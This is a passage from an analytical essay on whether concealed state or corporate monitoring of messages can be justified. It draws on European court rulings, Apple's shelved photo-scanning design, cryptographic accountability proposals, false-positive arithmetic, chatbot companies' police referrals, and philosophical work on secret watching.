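People don't notice when a company stores their records or an official looks at them, and the court thought this could create "a diffusely threatening feeling of being watched" that would discourage people from using their rights. A citizen "does not know which state authority knows what about him or her", but does know that the authorities may know a great deal. The court therefore required lawmakers to counteract the feeling with rules on openness, which would reduce speculation and let people discuss the surveillance in public. The court also wanted openness because, whatever people feel, they cannot challenge an unlawful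 use of their records if they never hear about it.

The rules are as follows:

1. The authorities should normally collect and use the data openly. In a criminal investigation, this usually means telling people before retrieving their records.
2. They may act secretly only if openness would defeat the purpose. Lawmakers may assume that it would when the aim is to prevent a danger or gather intelligence. In a criminal investigation, secrecy must be necessary in the particular case, and a judge must order it.
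3. A judge must in principle approve each retrieval in advance, whether it is open or secret. For the intelligence services, a body that parliament appoints may do this instead.
4. If the authorities acted secretly, they must afterwards tell the people whose records they asked for.
5. They may withhold this later notice only where that is absolutely necessary, for example because notice would put someone's life at risk. If they have compelling reasons never to tell a target, a judge must confirm the decision and review it regularly.
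6. They need not tell people whose records they obtained only by chance, if the effect was trivial and those people presumably have no interest in knowing. No judge has to confirm this.

The German law broke the second rule by letting the police retrieve records secretly as a matter of course. It also let them withhold notice from some targets without asking a judge.

If these rules applied to the screening system, lawmakers could assume that secrecy was necessary, since the aim is to prevent a danger. If an analyst opened someone's messages after a match, that person would be a target, so a judge would have to approve and the authorities would have to tell the person later. The gardener, whose messages produced no match, would be more like a bystander under the sixth rule.

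But the system would probably fail before anyone reached these details. The court accepted the storage of records partly because private companies held them, the records left out the contents of messages, and the state could get only the part it had good reason to request. It added that the state may not record everything citizens do with their freedom. The screening software reads the contents of every message, which is far more than the German companies stored. Its operators could fairly reply that it keeps nothing unless it finds a match, whereas the companies kept their records for six months.

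### Premise (2) turned round

According to premise (2), people feel controlled because they know someone is monitoring them. The German court instead attributed this feeling to what people don't know. If the court was right, publicity can reduce the feeling of being controlled, even though it seems to cause it.

However, the people the court described know that companies are storing their records, but not who looks at the records or why. They are like someone who has heard only a rumour about the screening system and might be reassured by the full act, with its limits, error rate and promise of later notice. So the court's argument gives a government a reason to say more only once people know a little. The case for revealing a system that nobody suspects depends on the court's other argument, about legal protection, which applies regardless of how people feel.

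The court did not test its claim about the feeling. It heard from technical and legal experts, officials and industry groups, and the judgment lists the subjects they covered, such as data security, crimes committed by phone or internet, and possible legal rules. None of the listed subjects concerned how people feel or behave when companies store their records. The court said only that storage "is capable of" creating the feeling, a cautious claim but one that would be very hard to disprove.

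Justice Schluckebier dissented. He saw no "objectifiable basis" for assuming that storage would intimidate anyone, since customers trust their phone companies and parliament had passed the law in public. The court's press release, *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional* (2010), reports that Justice Eichberger largely shared his criticism. The point about the public law doesn't quite answer the majority's worry about people who knew their data was stored but could not see how it was used. Studies of monitoring at work have mixed results and don't settle the matter either.

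When the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the underlying directive in 2014, it too said that using people's data without informing them was likely to make them feel constantly watched, and it also cited no studies. Judges can reasonably guard against a risk that nobody has measured. But if the case for notice depended only on that feeling, a survey showing that most Germans don't feel watched would defeat it, even though people would still need to know about a violation to challenge it.

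### When nobody can prove anything

Roman Zakharov, a Russian publisher, complained about a system in which companies did no filtering. An order required mobile phone operators to install equipment that let the security service intercept all calls without a judge's prior approval (EU Law Analysis, 2015). In Germany, by contrast, the phone company had to pick out the records a judge had approved and hand over only those, so an official who wanted more would have needed the company's help.

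In *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Article 8. Russia offered remedies only to people who could prove that someone had intercepted their calls. Strasbourg Observers (2015) points out that such proof is impossible to get without any system of notification.

The court also explained in this case when someone may challenge a surveillance law without evidence of having been a target. If a country has no effective remedies, it is not unreasonable for the public to suspect officials of abusing their powers, and anyone the law could affect may complain. If the remedies are effective, applicants must show that something about their own situation puts them at risk. The feeling of being watched thus counts for more when the state gives people no way to check whether they are, which fits Laborde's view that such a feeling can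 be warranted. Zakharov received no compensation because the court considered its finding of a violation sufficient.

### From suspects to everyone

In Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom, the court considered the system most like the screening system. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, intercepted huge numbers of communications on internet cables and used software to search them for "selectors" such as particular email addresses. In May 2021, the court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that hears its most important cases, accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk. It saw little use in requiring prior suspicion when the purpose was to discover unknown threats.

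The judges treated the intrusion as growing in stages, from when a system collects a message to when an analyst reads it. On this approach, software reading the gardener's messages would be an interference, but a much smaller one than an analyst reading them. Britain still lost, for three reasons. A minister rather than an independent body had authorised the interception, the warrant applications had not listed the categories of selectors, and analysts could search for a known person's details without prior internal approval.

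The court's main requirements now depend on whether officials are watching a suspect or searching in bulk.

| | Watching a suspect | Intercepting in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| What the law must make public | The offences, who can become a target, time limits, and how officials store and destroy material | The grounds for interception, whose messages officials may intercept, and how they select, examine, share and destroy them |
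| Who must authorise it | Preferably a judge, otherwise another sufficiently independent body | An independent body, which approves the purpose and the categories of selectors at the start |
| When officials may withhold later notice | As long as notice would endanger the purpose | Always, if anyone can complain to an independent body without proof |

None of this requires a government to publish its selectors, so a screening act could keep its trigger phrases secret. But British bulk interception was aimed mainly at foreign intelligence, and the judges did not approve a system that reads every message inside a country.

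Later rulings suggest that they would be reluctant to. In February 2024, in Podchasov v. Russia, the court rejected a law that made internet companies store everyone's messages for six months, give the security services direct access to them and help to decrypt them. That May, in Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland, it found fault with Polish surveillance law partly because people who suspected that officials had watched them could not get the surveillance reviewed. The seriousness of the crime matters as well. In June 2025, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the police may not secretly put software on a phone to read messages if the offence carries at most three years in prison, a limit that clearly would not apply to mass killing.

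### Hidden cameras at the checkout

Employers can sometimes monitor people secretly without asking a judge. In 2009, the manager of a supermarket in the province of Barcelona noticed that the stock did not match the sales. The losses from February to June came to more than €82,000. In mid-June, the manager installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and told the staff about them, but also hid cameras above the tills without telling anyone.

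The hidden cameras filmed employees stealing goods and helping customers and colleagues steal, for instance by scanning an item and then cancelling the purchase. After ten days, the supermarket dismissed 14 people. Five of them argued that the Spanish courts should not have accepted the recordings, because Spanish law required the employer to tell them before filming.

In *Case of López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights said that national courts should consider six questions in such cases:

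- Did the employer tell the staff about the monitoring clearly and in advance?
- How intrusive was it, given the place, the duration and the number of people who saw the results?
- Did the employer have a good enough reason?
- Would a less intrusive method have worked?
- What happened to the employees, and did the employer use the results only for the stated purpose?
- Were there safeguards, such as informing staff representatives or an independent body, or a way to complain?

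A smaller panel had found for the employees in 2018, but the Grand Chamber decided against them by 14 votes to 3. It said that only an overriding requirement to protect significant public or private interests could justify the lack of notice. The losses were large, and the manager reasonably suspected that several people were stealing together, so warning any member of staff might have defeated the purpose of the surveillance. The tills were in a place open to the public, where people can expect less privacy than in an office or a toilet. Only three people saw the recordings before the employees learned of them, and the employees could have complained to Spain's Data Protection Agency about the lack of notice.

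The judges also saw a problem with partial disclosure. The manager had announced the cameras at the doors, and the law required notice, so the staff could reasonably expect that nobody would film them elsewhere in the shop without telling them. The announcement made them less likely to suspect the hidden cameras. A government would mislead people in the same way if it disclosed its screening of messages but hid its screening of purchases.

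Judges De Gaetano, Yudkivska and Grozev dissented. They pointed out that prior notice was the only specific safeguard in the Spanish law and allowed no exceptions, yet the Spanish courts had treated the employer's failure to give it as irrelevant. In their view, a warning would have been enough to stop further thefts. It would not have helped identify who was responsible for the earlier ones, but the manager could have gone to the police for that. They thought an employer who wants to film people secretly should first have a third party verify that there is a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct.

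The last proposal seems better than the majority's approach. The supermarket had months of stock records to show such a person, so the extra step would hardly have prevented the investigation, and it would have stopped the employer from inventing a suspicion after seeing the film. Even if the majority was right, its reasons would do little to justify the screening system, which starts without any suspicion, never ends, and reads private messages. The system's defenders would have to rely almost entirely on the far greater harm it prevents.

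### What later notice gives back

Suppose the software wrongly flags someone, an analyst reads that person's messages for three months, and the person then receives a letter explaining what happened. The person can now go to court, seek compensation and have the copies destroyed. An analyst who expects the target to find out also has a reason to be careful from the start.

The letter comes too late for the target to object before the analyst reads the messages, or to save a painful conversation for a face-to-face meeting. It also does little to address Lazar's argument from authorisation, since people cannot authorise surveillance after it has ended. Later notice mainly helps with accountability, and only if the target can still find evidence and afford a lawyer.

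Later notice can also create felt control, because a letter from the security service reminds people of the monitoring and may make them expect further consequences. Someone who was unaware of the monitoring for three months may then spend years wondering whether it will happen again. For this reason, the Federal Constitutional Court allowed the authorities to stay silent about a measure that had no consequences if notice would only make the intrusion worse. But this exception lets officials decide that news of their own mistake would upset the victim too much. Where possible, it would be better to ask people in advance. A public register could let them choose whether to be told about a harmless false alert, much as the person with the birthday party chose not to know about the plans.

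### People who are never told

Most people whose messages the software screens would never receive a letter, and most would not need one. Writing to 50 million people each year to say that nothing had happened would repeat information already in the published act.

The harder case is someone whom the software flagged, whose messages an analyst read, and whom officials decide never to tell. This person gets no letter, just like someone who was never watched, so silence is more reassuring when such cases are rare. Suppose 500 people are wrongly flagged each year in a country of 50 million, and officials later inform 450 of them. The other 50 are never told, so anyone who hears nothing has about a one in a million chance of having been wrongly flagged that year. People can rely on that estimate only if they trust the figure of 450, so somebody independent has to check it.

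A complaints body is one alternative to notice. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which the European court considered in the Big Brother Watch case, accepts complaints from people who have no proof that they were watched. If it finds nothing unlawful, it tells them only that it has made no determination in their favour. This could mean that they were watched lawfully or not at all, so the answer protects secrets as a Glomar response does, by neither confirming nor denying surveillance. The tribunal is still much better than the Russian system, because it can examine secret files that the complainant will never see.

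The tribunal helps only people who suspect something, though. A nervous journalist may complain every year, but the gardener trusts the government and never complains, even if an analyst has been reading the gardener's messages out of curiosity. To protect the gardener, someone has to look for abuses without waiting for a complaint. The German commission in the Klass case could examine measures on its own initiative, order the minister to stop them and direct the minister to inform the target. Similarly, the 2010 ruling requires a judge to regularly review any decision never to tell a target. These checks can end an unlawful search even if its victim never learns of it, but the victim then cannot claim compensation or join any public argument about what went wrong.

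## Technical designs that publish the method and inspect little

Judges, and requirements to notify people afterward, restrain officials who can already read people's messages. Some engineers would rather build systems whose operators learn almost nothing about innocent people. The operators could then publish exactly how the system works, and most people might not mind, because they would have little to fear. Apple announced such a design in 2021, but the announcement caused so much alarm that Apple postponed the plan within weeks.

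### How Apple planned to search photos

Apple wanted to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that customers upload to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains the method, which has six main steps:

1. Child safety organisations turn each known image into a short number called a hash, which works like a fingerprint. Apple's algorithm, NeuralHash, gives a photo the same number after someone crops it, resizes it or makes it black and white.
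2. Apple keeps only the fingerprints that come from at least two organisations under different governments. It encrypts this list and installs it on every phone as part of the operating system.
3. When a customer uploads a photo, the phone compares its fingerprint with the encrypted list. It uses private set intersection, a way to find what two lists have in common without revealing the rest, and the customer can't find out whether the photo matched.
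4. The phone attaches a "safety voucher" to the photo. This is an encrypted packet that contains the result and a low-resolution copy.
5. Apple can open the vouchers of matching photos only once the account has passed a threshold number of matches. It can never open the other vouchers.
6. Apple's staff look at the low-resolution copies. If they see child abuse, they close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that works with the police. The customer can appeal.

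The threshold relies on a technique called secret sharing. Suppose you hide a number by drawing a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height. Someone who knows one other point on the line learns nothing about the number, since a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere, but with a second point they can draw the line and read the number off. It takes more points to determine a more complicated curve. In Apple's design, each matching photo supplied one point, and the hidden number was the key to the vouchers. Phones would also send some fake vouchers, so that Apple couldn't even count an account's matches below the threshold.

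### One in a trillion

Apple (2021) compared 100 million ordinary photos with the American list and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher (Apple called this a margin of two orders of magnitude). It expected to set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* describes publishing the threshold as a change of stance.

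The arithmetic is correct if false matches are independent. Someone with five million photos would then have five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 in 100 trillion. But if a parent takes 40 very similar pictures of a baby in a minute and one of them matches by accident, the others may too.

People can also produce false matches on purpose. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to moderate encrypted services, notes that security researchers found pairs of completely different images with the same NeuralHash fingerprint. Somebody could send such images to an enemy. Apple planned to check every match with a second kind of fingerprint before its staff looked at any pictures, and the staff would then see that the pictures were harmless. An innocent customer would therefore probably not be reported to the police, but a stranger might look at their photos first.

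### Why people objected

The main objection was that the system could be made to look for other things. In October 2021, 14 security experts made this case in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report on client-side scanning, which means searching data on people's own devices. They accepted that Apple had used some of the best people in the field. But software that compares photos with a list will work with any list. They argued that it would take only a policy decision to add other material to the list, and only a software update to extend the search to text and video. They also thought that criminals could evade the system and that attackers could exploit it.

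Apple had foreseen the worry about the list. A picture had to be submitted by at least two child safety organisations, so a single government could not add a picture of a protest through its own. Customers everywhere would get the same list, and could compare a fingerprint of the whole list on their phones with one that Apple published. Apple also published the mathematics of the matching, partly "to inform the public how the protocol works". These are real constraints, but two allied governments could press their organisations to add the same picture. The last protection would then be Apple's promise to refuse to report anything except child abuse, and republicans don't think self-restraint reduces domination.

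The digital rights group EFF says its supporters delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reports that Apple delayed the launch in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Sarah Gardner, who ran the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, then wrote to Apple asking it to honour the original plan. She argued that finding these images protects the privacy of the people abused in them, which is easy to overlook when the argument is about Apple's customers.

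In its reply, Apple (2023) said scanning would give data thieves new ways to attack and could create demand for searches of other kinds of content. It asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity. Two years earlier, Apple had offered outside audits and the published fingerprint as an answer to much the same question.

### Alarm before anything had happened

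Apple's system would have monitored people without their noticing, but Apple never switched it on, so people were reacting to what they thought its operators might do later. This fits (2a), which links felt control to hostile purposes and expected consequences. The cryptography limited what Apple could see under the announced rules, but many critics feared that the rules would change.

The critics were not typical of the public, however. For *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning*, Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 1,062 people in Germany. Each person read six scenarios in which software searched images or text messages, on a device or in online storage, and the police or a company investigated suspicious cases. Most people accepted scanning to fight child abuse or terrorism, but support fell sharply for crimes such as drug use and tax evasion. Searching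 people's own devices rather than online storage made no difference, although Geierhaas and colleagues thought on-device searching had been the experts' main complaint about Apple. Warning some participants about mass surveillance and mistakes had no detectable effect either.

Yet only 20% of those who supported scanning said they were not worried about misuse. Many supporters were therefore uneasy about monitoring they approved of, and under (3a) that sort of felt control would be weighed against the benefits. The scenarios didn't mention thresholds or encrypted lists, so the survey doesn't show whether Apple's precautions would have reassured anyone.

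### Why the screening system can't copy Apple

Apple's method finds copies of images that have already been identified. It could catch a person who shares a known bomb-making manual, but it would miss a new plot to kill people, because the plot isn't a copy of anything. To catch the plot, the screening system would need machine learning, in which software learns from examples to recognise new cases. Abelson and colleagues say this is usually the best way to filter text.

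But software of this kind makes more mistakes with ambiguous material. Geierhaas and colleagues summarise a warning from the security researcher Ross Anderson that attempts to detect the grooming of children in text messages have been very error-prone. Widespread scanning might produce more false matches than people could review.

The screening system could still use the same kind of threshold. If analysts could open nothing until five messages had matched, one tasteless joke would not expose anyone. But a killer who sent only four incriminating messages would also go undetected, so the designers would have to choose between sparing more innocent people and finding more plots.

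### Envelopes and proofs

The operators of a system like this want to keep some parts secret, such as a list of banned images or the name of a suspect. Two cryptographic tools let outsiders check facts about secret material without seeing it.

One is a commitment, a string of characters that a computer calculates from a document and the document's author publishes. Nobody can read the document from the string, and the author can't change the document without creating a mismatch. Suppose the operators of the screening system published a commitment to their trigger phrases in January, and a newspaper accused them in June of adding the name of an opposition party. An inspector could check whether the current phrases still matched the January string.

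The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend puts the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be fairly sure that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. The systems below use more advanced mathematics to do the same for statements about secret documents.

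### Checking a secret list

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three kinds of check for systems like Apple's.

Outside groups can certify the list, and the public can verify that they did. This helps only people who trust at least one of the groups. A list certified by both a child protection charity and a civil liberties group would reassure more people than one certified by two police forces.

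The operators can also prove that a particular lawful image, such as a famous photograph of a protest, is not on the list. But people have to think of the image first, and each proof covers only one image. If anyone could demand a proof for any image, criminals could use the service to test their own collections, so somebody has to decide which requests to answer.

Finally, users eventually receive notice of false matches. A German official can sometimes decide not to tell a person about a mistake because the news would only upset them. Building the notice into the system would leave less room for such decisions.

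Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ are more optimistic about the list in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022). They suggest publishing a single fingerprint of the whole database, making every search fail if the database no longer matches it, and letting a third party inspect the images. They admit that the law currently hinders the inspection but think this would be relatively easy to fix. The inspection is essential because the fingerprint shows only that the list hasn't changed, so a list that contained a protest photograph from the beginning would still match its fingerprint.

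### Checking a secret court order

American judges often approve requests for people's data in sealed orders, which the public can't see, and forbid the company holding the data from telling the person concerned. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a federal judge who handled such requests, found that courts forget about many of them. Companies reported some totals voluntarily. Google, for instance, received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, affecting 57,392 accounts.

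Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, proposed a public ledger to which people can add entries but from which nobody can delete them. It would work as follows:

1. A judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to the request they send the company, and a zero-knowledge proof that it fits a judge's order. They might prove that both documents name the same email address, for instance, without revealing the address.
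3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the order and can check it against the commitment.

Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. A forged signature would not have been enough under this system, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment.

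The courts could also publish national totals without revealing any judge's figures. In a simplified version with three regional courts, a judge who had signed seven orders would split that number into three random-looking parts, such as 52, −61 and 16, and send one to each court. Each court would add up the parts it received from all the judges. The three sums would add up to the national total, but no court could work out how many orders any one judge had signed.

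| What the mathematics can show | What people must still trust |
|---|---|
| Apple can't open vouchers below the threshold | Apple won't replace the software |
| The list hasn't changed since outside groups approved it | The groups looked carefully and nobody pressured them |
| A police request fits a judge's order | The judge had good reason to sign it |
| The published total matches the judges' figures | The judges recorded every order |

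The biggest weakness is that the ledger may not match what happened, since, as Frankle and colleagues acknowledge, no technology can force people to record what they really did. If the police send a company a request that differs from the one they posted, the company can report them. But if the police and the company collude, they can post nothing. The proposal then depends on a judge noticing the missing entries when prosecutors use the data in court. This protects less well against screening, because most people whom the software flags will never go on trial.

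The proposal was a working demonstration that courts had not adopted. In 2018, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, where several of the researchers worked, reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

Proving that officials follow a rule also doesn't show that the rule is good. Goldwasser and Park make a related proposal for secret laws in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, which opens with a passage from Franz Kafka. Kafka's narrator lives under laws known only to a small group of nobles. He is sure that the nobles apply the laws scrupulously, but still finds it "extremely painful" to be ruled by laws he doesn't know. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the nobles follow the laws without revealing the laws to him.

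### Half of those flagged are innocent

Even if outsiders could verify every part of the screening system, it would still make mistakes. Suppose it covers a billion people, of whom 1,000 are planning a massacre. It finds 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a million. Then:

- plotters flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990;
- innocent people flagged: 999,999,000 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1,000;
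- share of flagged people who are innocent: 1,000 ÷ 1,990 ≈ 50%.

Half the people the software flags are innocent, even though it almost never flags an innocent person, because innocent people outnumber plotters a million to one. That share depends heavily on how rare plotters are and how often the software makes mistakes.

| Plotters in a billion people | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who are innocent |
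|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 99% |

Wrongly matching only one person in a million is also a much harder target than wrongly matching only one message in a million. If each person sends 10,000 messages a year and the software wrongly matches three messages in 100 million, the rate Apple measured for photos, it will match about 300,000 innocent people in a billion every year. To get down to 1,000, the designers would need a threshold or far better software.

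Almost everyone could live under a system with these numbers without feeling it, but the thousand innocent people it flags each year will feel it strongly if the police come to the door. Since only about half of the people flagged are plotters, an alert might justify checking whether someone who bought fertiliser has a garden, but not breaking down their door. If analysts could clear nine out of ten innocent people without dismissing any plotters, the police would contact 990 plotters and 100 innocent people, but the analysts would still have read the private messages of all 1,000 innocent people.

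These people need a way to contest what happened. They should be told roughly what caused the alert so that they can explain it, and someone other than the original analyst should hear the explanation. If someone was innocent, the operators should also correct the records at every agency that received the alert, or that person may face the same questions at an airport two years later. Apple's plan offered less. Apple would close an account before the customer could appeal to get it back, and Apple itself would decide the appeal.

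### Monitoring that no human reads

Philosophers disagree about whether the gardener loses any privacy when the software reads the gardener's message, finds no match and keeps nothing. Kevin Macnish compares such cases to a diary left in a coffee shop, which a stranger has for half an hour and hands back unopened. The owner lost control of the diary for a while, but Macnish thinks the owner lost no privacy, because nobody read it. Others think that losing control over personal information is itself a loss of privacy.

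Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, avoids this dispute by distinguishing "access privacy", which the gardener keeps because no person has seen the message, from "control privacy", which the gardener loses. Königs argues that losing control privacy is not objectionable in itself. He imagines a stable democracy that collects huge amounts of data. Nobody can look at the data illicitly, the state uses it only to enforce laws legitimately and justly, and safeguards remove any risk that this will change. Königs thinks it would be irrational to object. He admits the idea makes him uneasy, but suggests this is because no real surveillance system has been so safe.

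This is persuasive if the question is whether anyone suffers harm. A republican might even agree with Königs here, since safeguards that strong would leave officials no power to interfere at their own discretion. But his description doesn't require citizens to know about the surveillance. If they didn't know, Lazar's argument from authorisation would still apply, because people can't authorise a system they have never heard of.

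Königs thinks real surveillance raises more serious questions of legitimacy. A democracy may decay and leave its surveillance system to a worse government, which is close to what Apple's critics feared. Surveillance may also help enforce laws whose punishments are too harsh. A five-year sentence for smoking cannabis does limited damage if the police catch one smoker in a thousand, but would be disastrous if software caught them all. And even established democracies don't make laws the way the main theories of democratic legitimacy require.

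Apple's design gave customers more protection than the diary's owner had from the stranger in the coffee shop. The stranger could have opened the diary but chose not to, whereas Apple's cryptography would have locked customers' data. But Apple also built that cryptography and could replace it with an update, so customers would have had less control than someone who keeps a diary at home.

Königs agrees with Macnish that software without "semantic understanding" differs from a human reader. This distinction may become harder to apply as language models improve, but how much the software reveals matters more. A fingerprint match gives an analyst one fact, while a language model that had processed all the gardener's messages could reveal whom the gardener was in love with, whether or not it understood love. If analysts can query the model freely, keeping human readers away from the messages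 offers little protection. So monitoring without human readers takes some control away from the people monitored, but whether it is acceptable depends mostly on who decides what the software looks for and what it may report.

### Chatbot companies and the police

Some AI companies already run systems that resemble the screening system. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) is mainly about how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. In the middle of the post, the company disclosed that when it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers can ban accounts, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police.

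The journalist Noor Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were furious. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* describes users who had believed that no human would see their chats. Critics also feared "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. These reports don't establish how many users were angry or whether they stopped confiding in ChatGPT. Part of the anger may have come from losing privacy that users thought they had, as reactance theory would predict.

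The post also left out basic facts. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reports that the German news site asked whether OpenAI scanned every conversation, including those of paying customers, and had received no answer by publication. Apple had explained its system in detail before switching it on, and later abandoned it. OpenAI disclosed a practice that was already running, gave few details and continued it. Other companies could conclude that disclosing monitoring late and briefly is safer, unless the law requires them to disclose it early and in full.

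Some referrals have led to criminal cases. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described where he would wait for her. Park (2026) reported for the South Korean news site iNews24 that OpenAI alerted the FBI and the police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none. Reviewers who see only a conversation can't easily check such claims. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another Florida case, in which a woman faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about violent ideas.

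Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing messages they have to examine. To one person, the work felt like reading other people's diaries. Such a small team reads fewer innocent people's chats, but it may also reach a real threat too late.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), which notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The total doesn't show how many conversations reviewers read, which would be about 400 at two per referral and about 20,000 at 100 per referral. It also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

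OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. The reports would need to include how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those a person read, and how many referrals were mistakes for outsiders to do the base-rate calculation. OpenAI can count the first two itself, but it can learn the third only if the police tell it what they found. Users can appeal a ban, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, but a successful appeal wouldn't undo a visit from the police.

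## Whether concealed monitoring can be justified

OpenAI told its users about its monitoring late and briefly, and a government might be tempted not to tell its citizens at all. That silence would be much easier to defend if monitoring people who never find out did not wrong them.

### The motel owner's excuse

Gerald Foos, who owned a motel near Denver, reportedly spied on his guests' intimate lives for several decades. The philosopher David Boonin (2017) notes that Foos called this "harmless" because the guests didn't know about it. Boonin thinks this view of harm is flawed, but many people believe that you can't be harmed by something you don't know about.

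*The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2021) partly supports Foos. It sorts nearly all privacy harms into two kinds. People suffer a subjective harm when they have the unwelcome sense of being watched, and an objective harm when someone uses information against them in a way they didn't expect or were forced to accept. Foos's guests suffered neither while he kept quiet, and the gardener suffers neither when the software scans a message about fertiliser, finds no match and keeps nothing.

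On one view, concealed monitoring does most of its harm when people discover it. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* considers a woman secretly photographed by a stranger. The photographs do her no practical harm, but learning about them may upset her, and the article counts her distress as a real harm even if it is as irrational as nightmares after a horror film. This has the odd consequence that whoever tells her seems to harm her more than the photographer did.

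Lowry Pressly, in an essay for The Point, explains what is odd about this. People who discover that a friend has betrayed them are angry about the betrayal, not about finding out. If nothing bad had happened before the discovery, they would have nothing to be angry about.

Pressly also tries to identify the earlier harm. He imagines a bored hacker on the other side of the world who sees everything you type and never does anything with it. Who you are depends partly on what other people know about you, so the hacker takes away some of your freedom to be one sort of person or another. If she has seen you reading about graffiti all night, then to her you can never be someone who wasn't interested in graffiti. Pressly isn't sure that this harm lasts once the hacker forgets, so his account is a poor fit for software that deletes the gardener's message a moment after scanning it, although it would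 apply to anyone whose messages an analyst had read.

But the gardener may have a complaint even without being harmed. If a neighbour borrows your car overnight without asking and returns it with a full tank, they have wronged you even though you are no worse off.

### Benn on secret watchers

In *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons*, which first appeared in 1971, the philosopher Stanley Benn argued that secret watching wrongs people in this way. His argument can be put like this:

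1. Respecting people as choosers means not secretly changing the situation in which they choose.
2. Whether someone is watching is part of that situation.
3. A secret watcher changes the situation and hides the change.

So a secret watcher fails to respect the people watched, even if the watching never harms them.

Benn's essay opens with a couple who go into the bushes because they expect nobody to see them there. If a birdwatcher is watching, they are giving a performance without knowing it. Similarly, when the gardener writes to a friend that a brother has started drinking again, the gardener means to confide only in the friend but, with the software running, is also telling the state.

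The gardener's belief that nobody else read the messages was true until the operators switched on the software, and they had good reason to expect that the gardener would go on believing it. This differs from the way people keep relevant facts from one another all the time, which might be raised as an objection. A friend may secretly find your poems dull, and you would choose differently if you knew, but the friend did nothing to make your belief false.

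Benn objected especially to watching people for reasons they could not share, so his argument is weaker against the screening system than against Foos. Foos's guests had no reason to want him in the attic, but the gardener has a reason to want the police to catch mass killers. If the gardener would happily have agreed to the screening, the operators' secrecy is more like that of people planning a surprise party. But the operators haven't asked, and out of 50 million people some would certainly have refused.

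### Doyle's perfect voyeur

Tony Doyle, in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009), argues that there is nothing wrong with covert watching or listening that nobody ever discovers or publicises. He thinks Benn, Daniel Nathan and James Moor all fail to show that it is wrong. But he accepts that voyeurism can do grave harm if anyone discovers or publicises it, and thinks the courts should punish it severely to that extent. He also admits that it is hard to stop feeling that perfect voyeurism is wrong.

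One way to support Doyle is to consider more remote watchers. Macnish, discussing Doyle's paper, gives the examples of an alien light years away who can't affect our lives, and historians who broke the cipher in which Samuel Pepys wrote his diary. Few people would worry about the alien. But if Benn is right, the alien alters our situation just as much as the birdwatcher alters the couple's, which seems too strong a claim about someone who can never reach us.

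John Draeger takes a middle position in *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* (2011). He finds voyeurism troubling even without harm or deceit, because people can use social conventions to show disrespect for others. A society has conventions about windows and letters but none about distant aliens, which would explain why Foos seems so much worse than the alien. Draeger's account also fits the gardener's case, since opening other people's letters is a familiar way to show them contempt.

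Doyle's argument applies, at most, to the screening of people like the gardener, whose messages never match. The system is designed to act on what it finds, so it isn't a perfect voyeur. If the software wrongly flags someone, an analyst reads their messages, and the police come to their door, the watching has affected that person's life.

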